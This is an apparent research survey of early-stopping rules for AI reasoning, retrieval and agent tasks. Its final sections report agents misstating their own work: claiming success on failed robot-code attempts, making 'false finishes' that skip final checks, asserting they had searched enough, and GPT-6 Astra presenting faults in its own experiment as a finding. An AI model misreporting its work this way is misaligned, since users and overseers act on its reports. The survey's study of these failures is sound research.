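The trial answers increased the number of tokens by only 2% to 3%. Using both parts of the score was at least as accurate as using either part alone on every problem set, and the difference was larger on hard problems such as those from AIME. This comparison covers only problems on which the system stopped early.

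The best weights are uncertain. Li and colleagues write that giving more weight to agreement raises accuracy, but their figures show the reverse. On Qwen3-8B, raising this weight from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.5% and average length from about 8,000 tokens to 6,700. When all five answers agree, a higher weight on agreement makes it easier for the combined score to pass the threshold with modest confidence, which may explain why the model stopped earlier.

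*SABER* also compares a weighted sum of two signals with a threshold, but it measures whether the reasoning stays stable when the system disturbs it. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* smooths each signal with a moving average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.3. If confidence jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 for one step, the smoothed value rises only to 0.635, so a brief spike can't end the trace.

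### The metacognitive harness

Cao and colleagues' metacognitive harness, a system built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, combines two ratings that the model gives, one before and one after solving a problem. The first is meant to be a gut feeling, so the prompt forbids any calculation. Once the model has answered, a classifier uses both ratings to estimate the probability that the answer is right. If the probability reaches a threshold (0.7 in the version they analysed), the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, with instructions to use a different method and address the doubts it wrote down earlier. If there are several attempts, a separate judge chooses one but can't write a new answer.

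The classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the pairs of ratings that accompany right answers and those that accompany wrong ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each model on 100 problems with known answers, none from the test sets. Each model needs its own because models use the rating scale differently, so 0.8 from one may mean much less than 0.8 from another.

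Combining the two ratings separated right answers from wrong ones little better than the rating given after solving, and for one model it did worse. For Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC was 0.757 for the combination and 0.745 for the later rating alone. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.835 for the combination and 0.873 for the later rating. The classifier mainly helps by turning ratings on an arbitrary scale into usable probabilities. These figures may overstate its performance, because Cao and colleagues tried 134 versions for each model and chose the best using the same 100 problems.

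Retrying selectively raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose among them scored only 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question instead of $0.78. Nearly all the benefit of retrying selectively came from problems where the model had doubted its first answer.

| Rating of the first answer | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, full system |
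|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

The same pattern appears in programming. Accuracy rose by 19.6 points on hard problems and fell by 0.7 points on easy ones.

Tests of the separate parts were too small to show what each one contributes. On 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%. It scored 45.0% with only the later rating, 42.0% with only the earlier one, and 42.0% when a handwritten formula replaced the classifier. The margin of error on each figure is about 10 points, so these differences are at least as uncertain as the small lead over random retries reported earlier.

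### Why the final choice ignores the ratings

The judge that chooses among the attempts sees only the problem, the reasoning and the answers, in random order. The system hides the ratings from the judge because choosing an attempt requires different information from deciding whether to retry. The system uses the ratings in the retry decision, where it has to distinguish problems the model can probably solve from those it probably can't. The judge has to tell right from wrong answers to the same problem.

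The ratings are much better suited to the first task, because they vary far more between problems than between attempts at the same one. If a model rates three attempts at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72, the problem is probably fairly hard for it, but the ratings are a poor reason to prefer the attempt with 0.74. The correct answer had the higher rating in the resistor example, but Cao and colleagues found that this did not happen reliably.

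A judge that saw the ratings might simply follow them. Cao and colleagues suspect that self-ratings depend more on superficial qualities, such as length and fluency, than on correctness. If so, the judge could choose a wrong but well-written attempt because of its rating, and would add little scrutiny of its own. In the small test, generating four attempts and choosing the highest-rated one scored 44.0%, the same as making one attempt.

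In the main experiment, at least one attempt was right on 62.2% of the questions, so a judge that always picked a right attempt when there was one would have scored 5.3 points higher.

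## Where should the stopping threshold be set?

The stopping rules described so far compare a score with a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.95, and researchers have mostly chosen these numbers by trying several. The best threshold for a given use depends on how much a better answer is worth and how much time and compute more reasoning would take.

### The value of another step

Computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), developed the general principle that a program should perform another computation only if the expected gain exceeds the computation's cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of the computations needed to achieve it. The program should stop when no available computation has a positive value.

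Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and a further check costs 1 cent, corrects half of wrong answers, and never introduces an error. If the current answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. That is worth 5 cents, so the model should continue. If the chance of error is only 1%, the same check is worth half a cent, and the model should stop.

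The principle also limits how long reasoning should last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of further steps under the best possible rule can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the first case above, knowing the right answer for certain would be worth at most 10 cents, so the best rule would take no more than ten further steps on average.

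A model's confidence in its answer doesn't measure how much more reasoning would improve it. A model may have low confidence in its answer to a problem it can't solve, but it should still stop if more reasoning wouldn't help. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier that repeatedly revises its prediction. A critic estimates how much further revision would improve the prediction, and the process stops when that estimate reaches zero. The classifier can therefore stop early on an ambiguous image while its prediction is still uncertain, or keep revising a confident mistake if the critic's estimate is above zero. This worked for images, but a language model's confidence score doesn't include an estimate of how much further reasoning would help.

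An extra reasoning step can use up time as well as money. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory task in which a model had to accept or reject a sample. The model rejected the sample in its fast mode but accepted it after a little reasoning. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, the reasoned answer arrived too late, so the system fell back on rejection and the extra reasoning had no benefit.

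*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula:

utility = correctness − price per token × tokens used

A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, using 5,000 tokens subtracts a tenth of the value of a right answer. If the penalty is ten times larger, the same number of tokens cancels out the full value. A stopping rule trained for one penalty can therefore be wrong for another, so the method in that paper learns to predict correctness separately and refits only the stopping decision when the penalty changes.

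Estimating the value of every possible sequence of future steps is hard, so a common shortcut is to consider only the next step. Hay and colleagues show that this tends to stop too early. Suppose a check has two steps that cost 1 cent each, and only the second can reveal an error. The whole check may be worth 5 cents, but the first step gains nothing by itself, so the shortcut stops before taking it. The shortcut is exactly right when a step that isn't worth taking now would also not be worth taking in any state that could follow.

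### Deriving a threshold

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) gives conditions under which looking one step ahead is enough. In its setup, a model repeatedly revises a piece of work. After each revision, the system has a score x, from 0 to 1, for the best version so far. Stopping gives a reward of βx, where β is the value of a perfect score. Each further revision subtracts c from the total reward, and the system allows at most N revisions.

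Let V_k(x) be the most the system can expect to earn, after future costs, when it has made k revisions and its best score is x. The *Bellman equation* compares the two available choices:

V_k(x) = max { βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] }

The first term is the payoff from stopping now. The second is the payoff from continuing, where x′ is the best score after the next revision and E is the average over that revision's possible results. After N revisions the system has to stop, so V_N(x) = βx.

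One can solve the equation by working backwards. With one revision left, continuing earns −c + β × E[x′] on average. This is better than βx only if the expected gain is worth more than the cost, so the system should stop when:

β × E[x′ − x] ≤ c

The stopping threshold is the same no matter how many revisions remain, because a revision that isn't worth making on its own can't lead to a later one that is. The system keeps the best version, so the score never falls, and revisions have *diminishing returns*, meaning that a higher score leaves a smaller expected gain. If a revision isn't worth making at a score of 0.8, no later revision will be either, since the score can only stay at 0.8 or rise.

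Suppose each revision has a 50% chance of closing half the gap to a perfect score and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The expected gain at a score of x is then (1 − x) ÷ 4. If a perfect score is worth 20 cents and a revision costs 1 cent, the system should keep revising while the score is below 0.8.

| Best score so far | Expected gain in score | Value of that gain | Decision at a cost of 1 cent |
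|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.150 | 3.0 cents | Continue |
| 0.70 | 0.075 | 1.5 cents | Continue |
| 0.85 | 0.0375 | 0.75 cents | Stop |

At a score of 0.70, stopping earns 14 cents. Continuing earns an average of 14.5 cents if one revision is left and 14.75 cents if two are left, so continuing is better in both cases. Doubling the value of a perfect score to 40 cents raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

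### The coding experiment

Hammar and colleagues tested their rule on EffiBench, a benchmark of how efficiently code runs. They first had three commercial models, Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1, revise their code ten times on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions, while each revision cost another 0.25 to 1 cent, depending on the model. The researchers used these data to estimate the gain from a revision at each score, then computed a threshold for each model at four values of β.

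On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule had the highest payoff after costs in all 12 combinations of model and β. It beat both an adaptive rule from earlier work and stopping after a fixed number of revisions, from one to six. The best fixed number depended on β and was lower when quality mattered less.

In this experiment, the system scored each version by running it against a set of tests, not by judging its own work. A version that failed scored zero, and the rest were scored on running time and memory use. The system also kept the best version so far, so a bad revision cost money but never made the result worse. Hammar and colleagues rely on this safeguard in their proof. The experiment therefore supports the rule for work that a program can check, such as code with a good set of tests.

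### What goes wrong with a noisy score

If the score is the model's own estimate, quality can fall even when the system keeps the highest-rated version. Suppose every version has a true quality of 0.5, and the model rates each one 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.65, the system stops at the first version the model overrates, and it has a 99.9% chance of reaching one within ten attempts. It then reports a score of 0.7 for work that is no better than the first draft.

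Diminishing returns are also less certain in a reasoning trace. When counting multiples of 3 or 5, the model could restate its answer of 53 several times before accounting for the overlap between the lists. The expected gain from further reasoning would be small at first and then jump, so a rule that assumes steadily shrinking gains would stop too soon.

A critic that makes mistakes limits what any threshold can achieve. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit for a critic that accepts or rejects each answer:

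odds that an accepted answer is right = (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted) × odds before checking

Suppose a critic accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which makes it four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the model is right half the time, 80% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 10% of the time, acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:9 to 4:9, so 31% of accepted answers are right. Generating new answers until the critic accepts one gives a 95% chance of an acceptance within ten independent attempts, but the accepted answer still has only a 31% chance of being right.

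Checking each answer repeatedly with the same critic can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of the candidate answers are right, and the critic always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the others have a 5% chance. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks accepts 60% of them, because it accepts all of the first group and none of the second. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

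### The problem of repeated looks

A rule that is fairly reliable at any one check can become unreliable when the system applies it many times. Suppose a rule has a 5% chance of a false "stop" at each check. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false stop is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Checks along a single trace aren't independent. They cover mostly the same text and tend to fail together, so the true figure will usually lie between 5% and 64%. Even so, an error rate measured at one point in a trace isn't reliable for a rule that runs after every paragraph.

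The same problem affects scientific experiments when researchers keep checking the data and stop once the result looks good. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when researchers do this. A simple remedy is to divide the allowed error among the checks. Allowing a 0.25% chance of error at each of 20 checks keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%, whether or not the checks are independent, but a rule that strict will rarely stop early.

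An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often the system looks at it. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and, at each check, bets part of it that the signal will be above its recent trend. If the signal has no real tendency to rise, the gambler can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich by luck:

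P(wealth ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α

If α is 0.05, the system stops when the wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole trace is at most 5%. If every check multiplied the wealth by 1.2, the system would stop after 17 checks.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* applies e-processes to reasoning traces. Its most effective signal is the number of consecutive matching trial answers, which the system compares with a slow moving average. A second e-process grows when the signal falls, and the system gives up on the problem if this e-process reaches its limit before the first one does. The method needs no labeled examples.

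However, the 5% limit applies to false alarms in the signal, not to wrong answers. When a model starts to repeat a wrong answer, the run of matching answers rises above its trend, so stopping there doesn't count as a false alarm. Lowering α reduced the number of wrong exits in the paper's tests, but α isn't the rate of wrong exits. The moving average also lags behind the signal, so a slow drift can break the assumption behind the limit.

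*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes on complete responses, which are independent of each other. This independence simplifies the statistics, but the method certifies only that an answer is the model's dominant one, which can still be wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from labeled examples

*Risk control* chooses the threshold based on a limit on the error rate. An operator sets the limit, runs the complete stopping rule on problems with known answers, and picks the threshold that uses the least computation while keeping the error rate reliably below the limit. Each trace counts once, however many times the rule checks it, so the measured error rate already includes the effect of repeated checks.

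The operator needs a safety margin because a rule can do well on a small sample by chance. A rule that makes two errors on 50 problems has an observed error rate of 4%, but a rule with a true error rate of 8% would make two or fewer errors about 23% of the time.

Dong and colleagues, whose trained classifier is described in the previous section, set the margin with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which treats every threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. For an error limit of 5%, they calculate the probability that a rule with an error rate of exactly 5% would make as few errors as they observed, and they accept the threshold only if that probability is at most 5%. Even a rule that makes no errors needs 59 examples to pass, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. They test thresholds from most to least cautious and stop at the first failure, so that testing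 many thresholds doesn't increase the chance of accepting an unsafe one.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use a related method that adds a correction to the observed error rate that is larger for smaller samples. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on AIME competition problems, using 50 labeled examples and repeating the test on 40 random splits of the data. Without the correction, the average error rate was acceptable, but many individual runs exceeded the limit. Adding the correction consistently kept the error rate below the limit.

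These limits apply to errors from stopping early as a share of all questions, not as a share of early exits. If a rule stops early on 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of those wrong, its risk is 5%, even though half of its early answers are wrong.

The two papers also count different mistakes. Conformal Thinking counts every wrong answer returned because the model was confident. Dong and colleagues count only *lost* questions, which full reasoning would have answered correctly. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B's trial answers for someone's age were 99, 99, 112, 119 and then 109, which was correct and didn't change again. A rule that stopped at 112 would lose the question.

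### Giving up on hopeless problems

A rule that stops only when the model is confident saves few tokens on problems the model can't solve. Confidence never reaches the threshold, so the model keeps reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Conformal Thinking therefore uses two thresholds. The system returns an answer if confidence rises above the upper one and gives up if it falls below the lower one.

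The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its token budget. A fixed one would end the trace only if the model became less confident, whereas a rising one also catches a model that is making no progress. With one possible setting, the model would need a confidence of 0.07 a quarter of the way through its budget, 0.45 halfway through and 0.83 at three quarters. The formula is an S-shaped curve:

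minimum confidence = l + (u − l) ÷ (1 + e^(−c × (tokens used − s × budget)))

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values, s sets where on the budget the curve rises, and c sets how steeply it rises. The example uses l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 10 divided by the budget.

Giving up also risks missing a right answer that the model would have found later. Wang and colleagues measure this loss as the share of trial answers, from the stopping point to the end of the budget, that would have been right. If the system gives up at step 6 of 10, and three of the five trial answers from steps 6 to 10 would have been right, the loss is 0.6. A right answer that would have appeared only briefly therefore counts for less.

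The lower threshold helps more when the model can solve fewer of the problems. Wang and colleagues combined AIME and GPQA questions in different proportions. When Qwen3-8B could solve three-quarters of them, the upper threshold provided most of the token savings. When it could solve only half or a quarter, the upper threshold alone saved little, and adding the lower one cut token use substantially at similar accuracy.

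The e-process paper compared its method with Conformal Thinking on 12 combinations of model and mathematics problem set. When both methods could use at most half of the tokens and were allowed to give up, the e-process method scored 57% and the best version of Conformal Thinking scored 44%. When neither could give up, the gap narrowed to 57% versus 55%. Full reasoning scored 73%, so halving the tokens lowered accuracy by at least 16 percentage points under either method. The e-process method's accuracy also depended heavily on the signal it used. When it could give up, using token-probability confidence instead of matching answers lowered its accuracy at half the tokens from 57% to 36%.

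### When does a learned rule beat a simple one?

The simplest stopping rule gives every problem the same number of tokens. An operator can choose this number with risk control, as with a confidence threshold. The rule needs only one trial answer and no trained classifier. Dong and colleagues argue that any more complex rule should have to outperform it.

With a 5% limit on lost questions, stopping rules based on a single signal saved less than a fixed cut-off in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. A learned classifier did better, but on average it saved only slightly more than the fixed cut-off (22.7% versus 20.5%).

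The results behind the average varied widely between tasks. The learned rule did best where some questions need far more reasoning than others. For a tenth of the GPQA questions they could solve, the Qwen3 models settled on the right answer only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed cut-off has to be long enough for most of these questions, so it saved only 4% to 5%, while the learned rule saved 11% to 19%.

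The fixed cut-off's lead on MMLU-Pro, mentioned earlier, is largely due to the 18% to 41% of questions that the models got wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions can't lower accuracy, so a fixed cut-off can safely shorten the reasoning on all of them, while a rule that waits for signs of a good answer may let the reasoning continue.

Which rule is better also depends on how many errors the operator will accept. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the ranking changed at least once as the error limit rose from 5% to 20%. On GPQA with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

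The price of re-sent text also matters, because a system without access to stored calculations has to send the whole trace again for each trial answer. The table shows the savings for Qwen3-32B when the learned rule checks at up to 14 points. Prices for re-sent text are relative to the price of newly written text.

| Price of re-sent text | School mathematics, fixed cut-off | School mathematics, learned rule | MMLU-Pro, fixed cut-off | MMLU-Pro, learned rule |
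|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| 2.5% | 32.6% | 44.5% | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |

A price of 25% is typical of commercial interfaces that charge for re-sent text as ordinary input. At that price, every version of the learned rule that met the risk limit cost at least as much as full reasoning. Checking less often reduces the cost of checking but gives the system fewer chances to stop.

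For a deployed service, Dong and colleagues recommend testing both kinds of rule on the service's own questions and using the cheapest rule that passes. When re-sent text was free, this saved an average of 23.7%, slightly more than using either kind everywhere. It worked less well with little data, saving 11.6 percentage points less than the better rule on a task with only 99 calibration questions, because comparing two kinds of rule requires a stricter test for each.

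With Qwen3-8B, average response time also fell in proportion to the number of tokens. The fixed cut-off shortened the slowest responses most, because it affects only long traces. On MMLU-Pro, nine out of ten responses finished within 48 seconds under the fixed cut-off, compared with 63 under the learned rule and 139 under full reasoning.

### When the guarantees lapse

Risk control assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Dong and colleagues calibrated each rule on one task and used it on another. The fixed cut-off and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, after calibration on school mathematics, the fixed cut-off lost 22.6% of the harder MATH-500 questions and the learned rule lost 21.6%.

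Trace length explains much of the pattern. Rules calibrated on tasks with short traces usually stopped too early on tasks with longer ones. Rules calibrated on long traces rarely broke the limit on tasks with shorter ones, but they wasted tokens. In that direction, the fixed cut-off saved an average of 6.7%, while one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that moving from short to long traces caused problems, mainly for the lower threshold, whose schedule depends on length. But their corrected thresholds stayed within the limit when the calibration and test questions came from different sets, AIME and GPQA, so a change of task doesn't always break the guarantee.

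To use two thresholds, Wang and colleagues must also assume that risk moves steadily in one direction as a threshold changes, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't raise the error rate of the upper one. The second assumption could fail if the system gave up on more solvable problems than unsolvable ones. Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely unless the questions change drastically.

Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 of Dong and colleagues' cases. But an operator first has to notice that the questions have changed. The service's answers don't reveal this, because a model that stops early never produces the answer that full reasoning would have given. The operator has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers and count how many correct answers the stopping rule would have lost. This is practical for the mathematics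 and multiple-choice questions in these studies, which a program can grade, but it would be much harder for essays or open-ended research.

Even a valid guarantee limits only the average risk. If one question in ten is hard, and stopping early loses the correct answer on 40% of the hard questions and 1% of the others, the overall risk is 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit. A user with a hard question could not tell a wrong answer from a correct one, so Dong and colleagues advise keeping full reasoning available wherever a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

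## How does a system judge that it has enough evidence, or that a long task is done?

Unlike most mathematics problems, many questions depend on facts that the model has to look up. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. If it can search repeatedly, it has to decide after each search whether to answer or search again. An *agent*, a system that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, must also decide whether its task is finished, or whether the task is even possible.

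### Enough evidence and confidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as sufficient if the retrieved passages support a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is where Bob was born, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient. The evidence becomes sufficient if other passages add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

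This definition depends only on the question and the passages, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Sufficient evidence can still be false. If a page gives the wrong birthplace for Bob, it still counts as sufficient, and an answer based on it would be wrong even though the page supports it.

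Confidence is different from having enough evidence because a model can also draw on its memory. When the evidence was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some of those questions needed only a yes or no, where guessing is right half the time, and for others the model supplied the missing fact from memory. A system that refused to answer without sufficient evidence would lose these correct answers.

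A model can also become more willing to answer without good reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval, but only 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any retrieved text at all may raise a model's confidence.

Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both a sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, then had the system decline the questions with the lowest scores. They tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, its accuracy was more than 5% higher than with confidence alone. The benefit varied, and the sufficiency label added nothing for a smaller model on a harder set of questions.

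### When to stop searching

The simplest method is to ask the model. *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that lists the searches so far and their results, and has the model reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it has "enough information to answer the main query".

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, instead use two signals familiar from the mathematics experiments, agreement between answers and token probabilities. Their system ranks the passages once, then shows the model one more in each round, up to five. The model gives an answer every time, and the system stops when both of these conditions hold:

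1. The answer is the same as in the previous round.
2. The estimated probability that it is right is above 0.25.

The estimate comes from the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens at the start of the answer. The researchers used 100 questions with known answers to convert that gap into a probability.

In one example, the model had to name the Shakespeare play whose 1979 film had a certain poet in the cast. After one passage, it answered *Titus Andronicus*, with an estimated probability of 0.30. A rule based on confidence alone would have stopped there. The second passage described the 1979 film, and the model changed its answer to *The Tempest*, which was correct. It repeated this answer in the third round, and the system stopped.

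The table shows averages for three open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters on two sets of questions. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rule | F1 | Rounds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always one round | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Always three rounds | 54.0 | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.4 | 3.13 |
| Always five rounds | 60.5 | 5.00 |
| Earliest right answer, chosen with the answer key | 65.3 | 1.61 |

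TASR used 37% fewer rounds than always reading five passages, but scored 3 points lower. Its lead over three fixed rounds came mostly from one model, Gemma, and shrank to 0.7 points when the system searched much larger collections, such as all of Wikipedia. The last row shows how much a better stopping rule could gain. It also shows that reading more can do harm, since some right answers became wrong as passages accumulated.

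Agreement seems safer here than in mathematics. Without the probability condition, the rule stopped on a repeated wrong answer before the key passage had appeared in only about 3% of cases. One likely reason is that each round adds a new passage, so the system repeats an answer only after seeing new evidence, whereas trial answers within a single reasoning trace are repeated without any.

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless because they rated themselves 5 out of 5 in 96.5% of cases. The accuracy of those ratings also changed during the search. Answers that the Qwen model rated 5 were right 44% of the time after one passage and 64% after five, so a fixed threshold would have been too lenient early on.

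### Training a judge of sufficiency

In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to judge whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer a question and to list any missing information. This judge monitored Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a search engine through trial and error. In a preliminary sample of 200 questions, a perfect judge could have removed 25% of the searches without losing any correct answers.

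The trained judge removed 3.7% of the searches on 800 new questions, while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the search early on 69 questions, and the model's answer was wrong on 27 of them. Only six questions went from right to wrong, largely because Search-R1 would have missed many of the 27 anyway. Luo had set the threshold so that at least 90% of "stop" judgements would be right, but on the new questions only 62% were. The threshold was based on just 11 "stop" judgements, too few for a reliable estimate. The 3.7% saving doesn't account for the computation needed to run the judge.

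An earlier version of the judge, trained only to label the evidence sufficient or insufficient, ranked stopping points better than the untrained model did but lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 31.5%. The system ends the search at the first "stop" it receives, so later judgements cannot correct a premature one.

An accurate judgement of the current answer may not be enough to decide when to stop. Park, Cho and Lee (*Stop-RAG*, 2025) point out that a confident early answer may still be incomplete. A poor answer may come from too many irrelevant passages, in which case another search could make it worse. Their controller therefore estimates both the quality of an answer given now and the best quality the system could reach by continuing.

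To train the controller, Park and colleagues let the system search up to its limit and scored eight answers at every point. Suppose the average score is 0.4 now, 0.3 after the next search and 0.8 after the one after that. The value of continuing is 0.8, so the controller learns to continue even though the next search lowers the score. A rule that considered only the next search would stop at 0.4. They report that, on three sets of multi-step questions, their method beat both a fixed number of searches and asking the model.

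### Searching after the evidence has dried up

A model may judge its evidence correctly but not act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions, a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs the tool failed, temporarily or permanently, and returned passages about unrelated questions. To avoid influencing the agents, the researchers asked a copy of each model whether the latest result was useful.

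The seven models rated 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the models each answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped but mostly didn't make them respond to the evidence. Telling models of 7 to 8 billion parameters how many actions they had left made them answer, but usually on the last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth action and gained no accuracy. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked.

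The researchers then moved the decision to a governing module, which forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Haiku's average success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8% across six conditions, one with no tool failures and five with different patterns of failure. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly followed the evidence unprompted, gained about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

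The enforced rule mainly saves searches. Stating the limit without enforcing it produced about as many right answers on three of the four open models, and many more on the fourth. The threshold of five suits an experiment in which tools that recover do so after at most three failures, but a real tool might take longer. An agent that answers after five useless results is relying on memory, so it may be right, but it has no better evidence than when it started.

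Agents can also stop searching too soon, especially when the first results look acceptable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer their choices. On the hard set, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts ended on page 1 of 88, with a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had chosen well.

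### Recognizing an impossible task

Sometimes no amount of further work will help. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks. They had three models complete ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People who checked a sample confirmed that about 94% of the tasks were impossible. The researchers told the agents to judge first whether the task was feasible, and to stop if a necessary tool was missing.

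The nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (the small Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks. Longer tasks were harder to judge, and on simulated airline and retail customer service, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99% of the time. Using one model to plan and another to carry out the plan reduced the average error from 54.6% to 17.5%.

A model that refused every task would score perfectly on this measure, so it's important to know how often agents abandon tasks they could complete. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents wrongly declared a task impossible in 1 of 1,440 solvable episodes, but they recognized only 32 of 360 unsolvable ones. The models tested included the much older GPT-4o. Still, a system could reasonably trust such an agent when it gives up, but would learn very little from its decision to continue.

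### Recognizing a finished task

An agent can also reach its goal but fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and handle objects, and counted reaching the goal separately from reporting it. The open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success only four times.

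False claims of success are more dangerous, because the user may act on them. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents that wrote code to control a robot claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. They also recognized most of their real successes, so their claims of success were right about 95%, 73% and 73% of the time. The agent that failed least often made the most reliable claims, partly because it had fewer failures to misreport.

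On long tasks, an agent may do most of the work and then skip the final checks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) calls this a "false finish". Most failed runs on this benchmark ran out of time, but in 124 runs the agent stopped on its own. Some of these agents had nearly completed the task and had plenty of time left, but their work failed the hidden tests. Kimi K2.6 stopped much earlier, with an average score of 0.11.

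Extra revision doesn't always improve the work. In an experiment described by IBM, models drew pictures and repeatedly revised them, and in all eight scored runs the final drawing was worse than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times, although its best version came at about the fifth attempt. A system could avoid this problem by keeping its best version, but it would need to be able to identify which version was best.

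### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Research is an especially hard case because no program can check whether a project is complete. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's regular tasks and graded their work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

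A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why judging evidence is difficult in research. The model ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It had plenty of data, but they reflected a fault in its own experiment.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But a first attempt is sometimes enough for simpler work. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

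An outside check can keep an agent working past its first attempt. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to write its report after one shallow pass, as soon as it had a defensible result. An external loop blocked one of these early stops because the agent's candidate was no better than the baseline, given the noise in the scores. The evidence comes from a few logged runs, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

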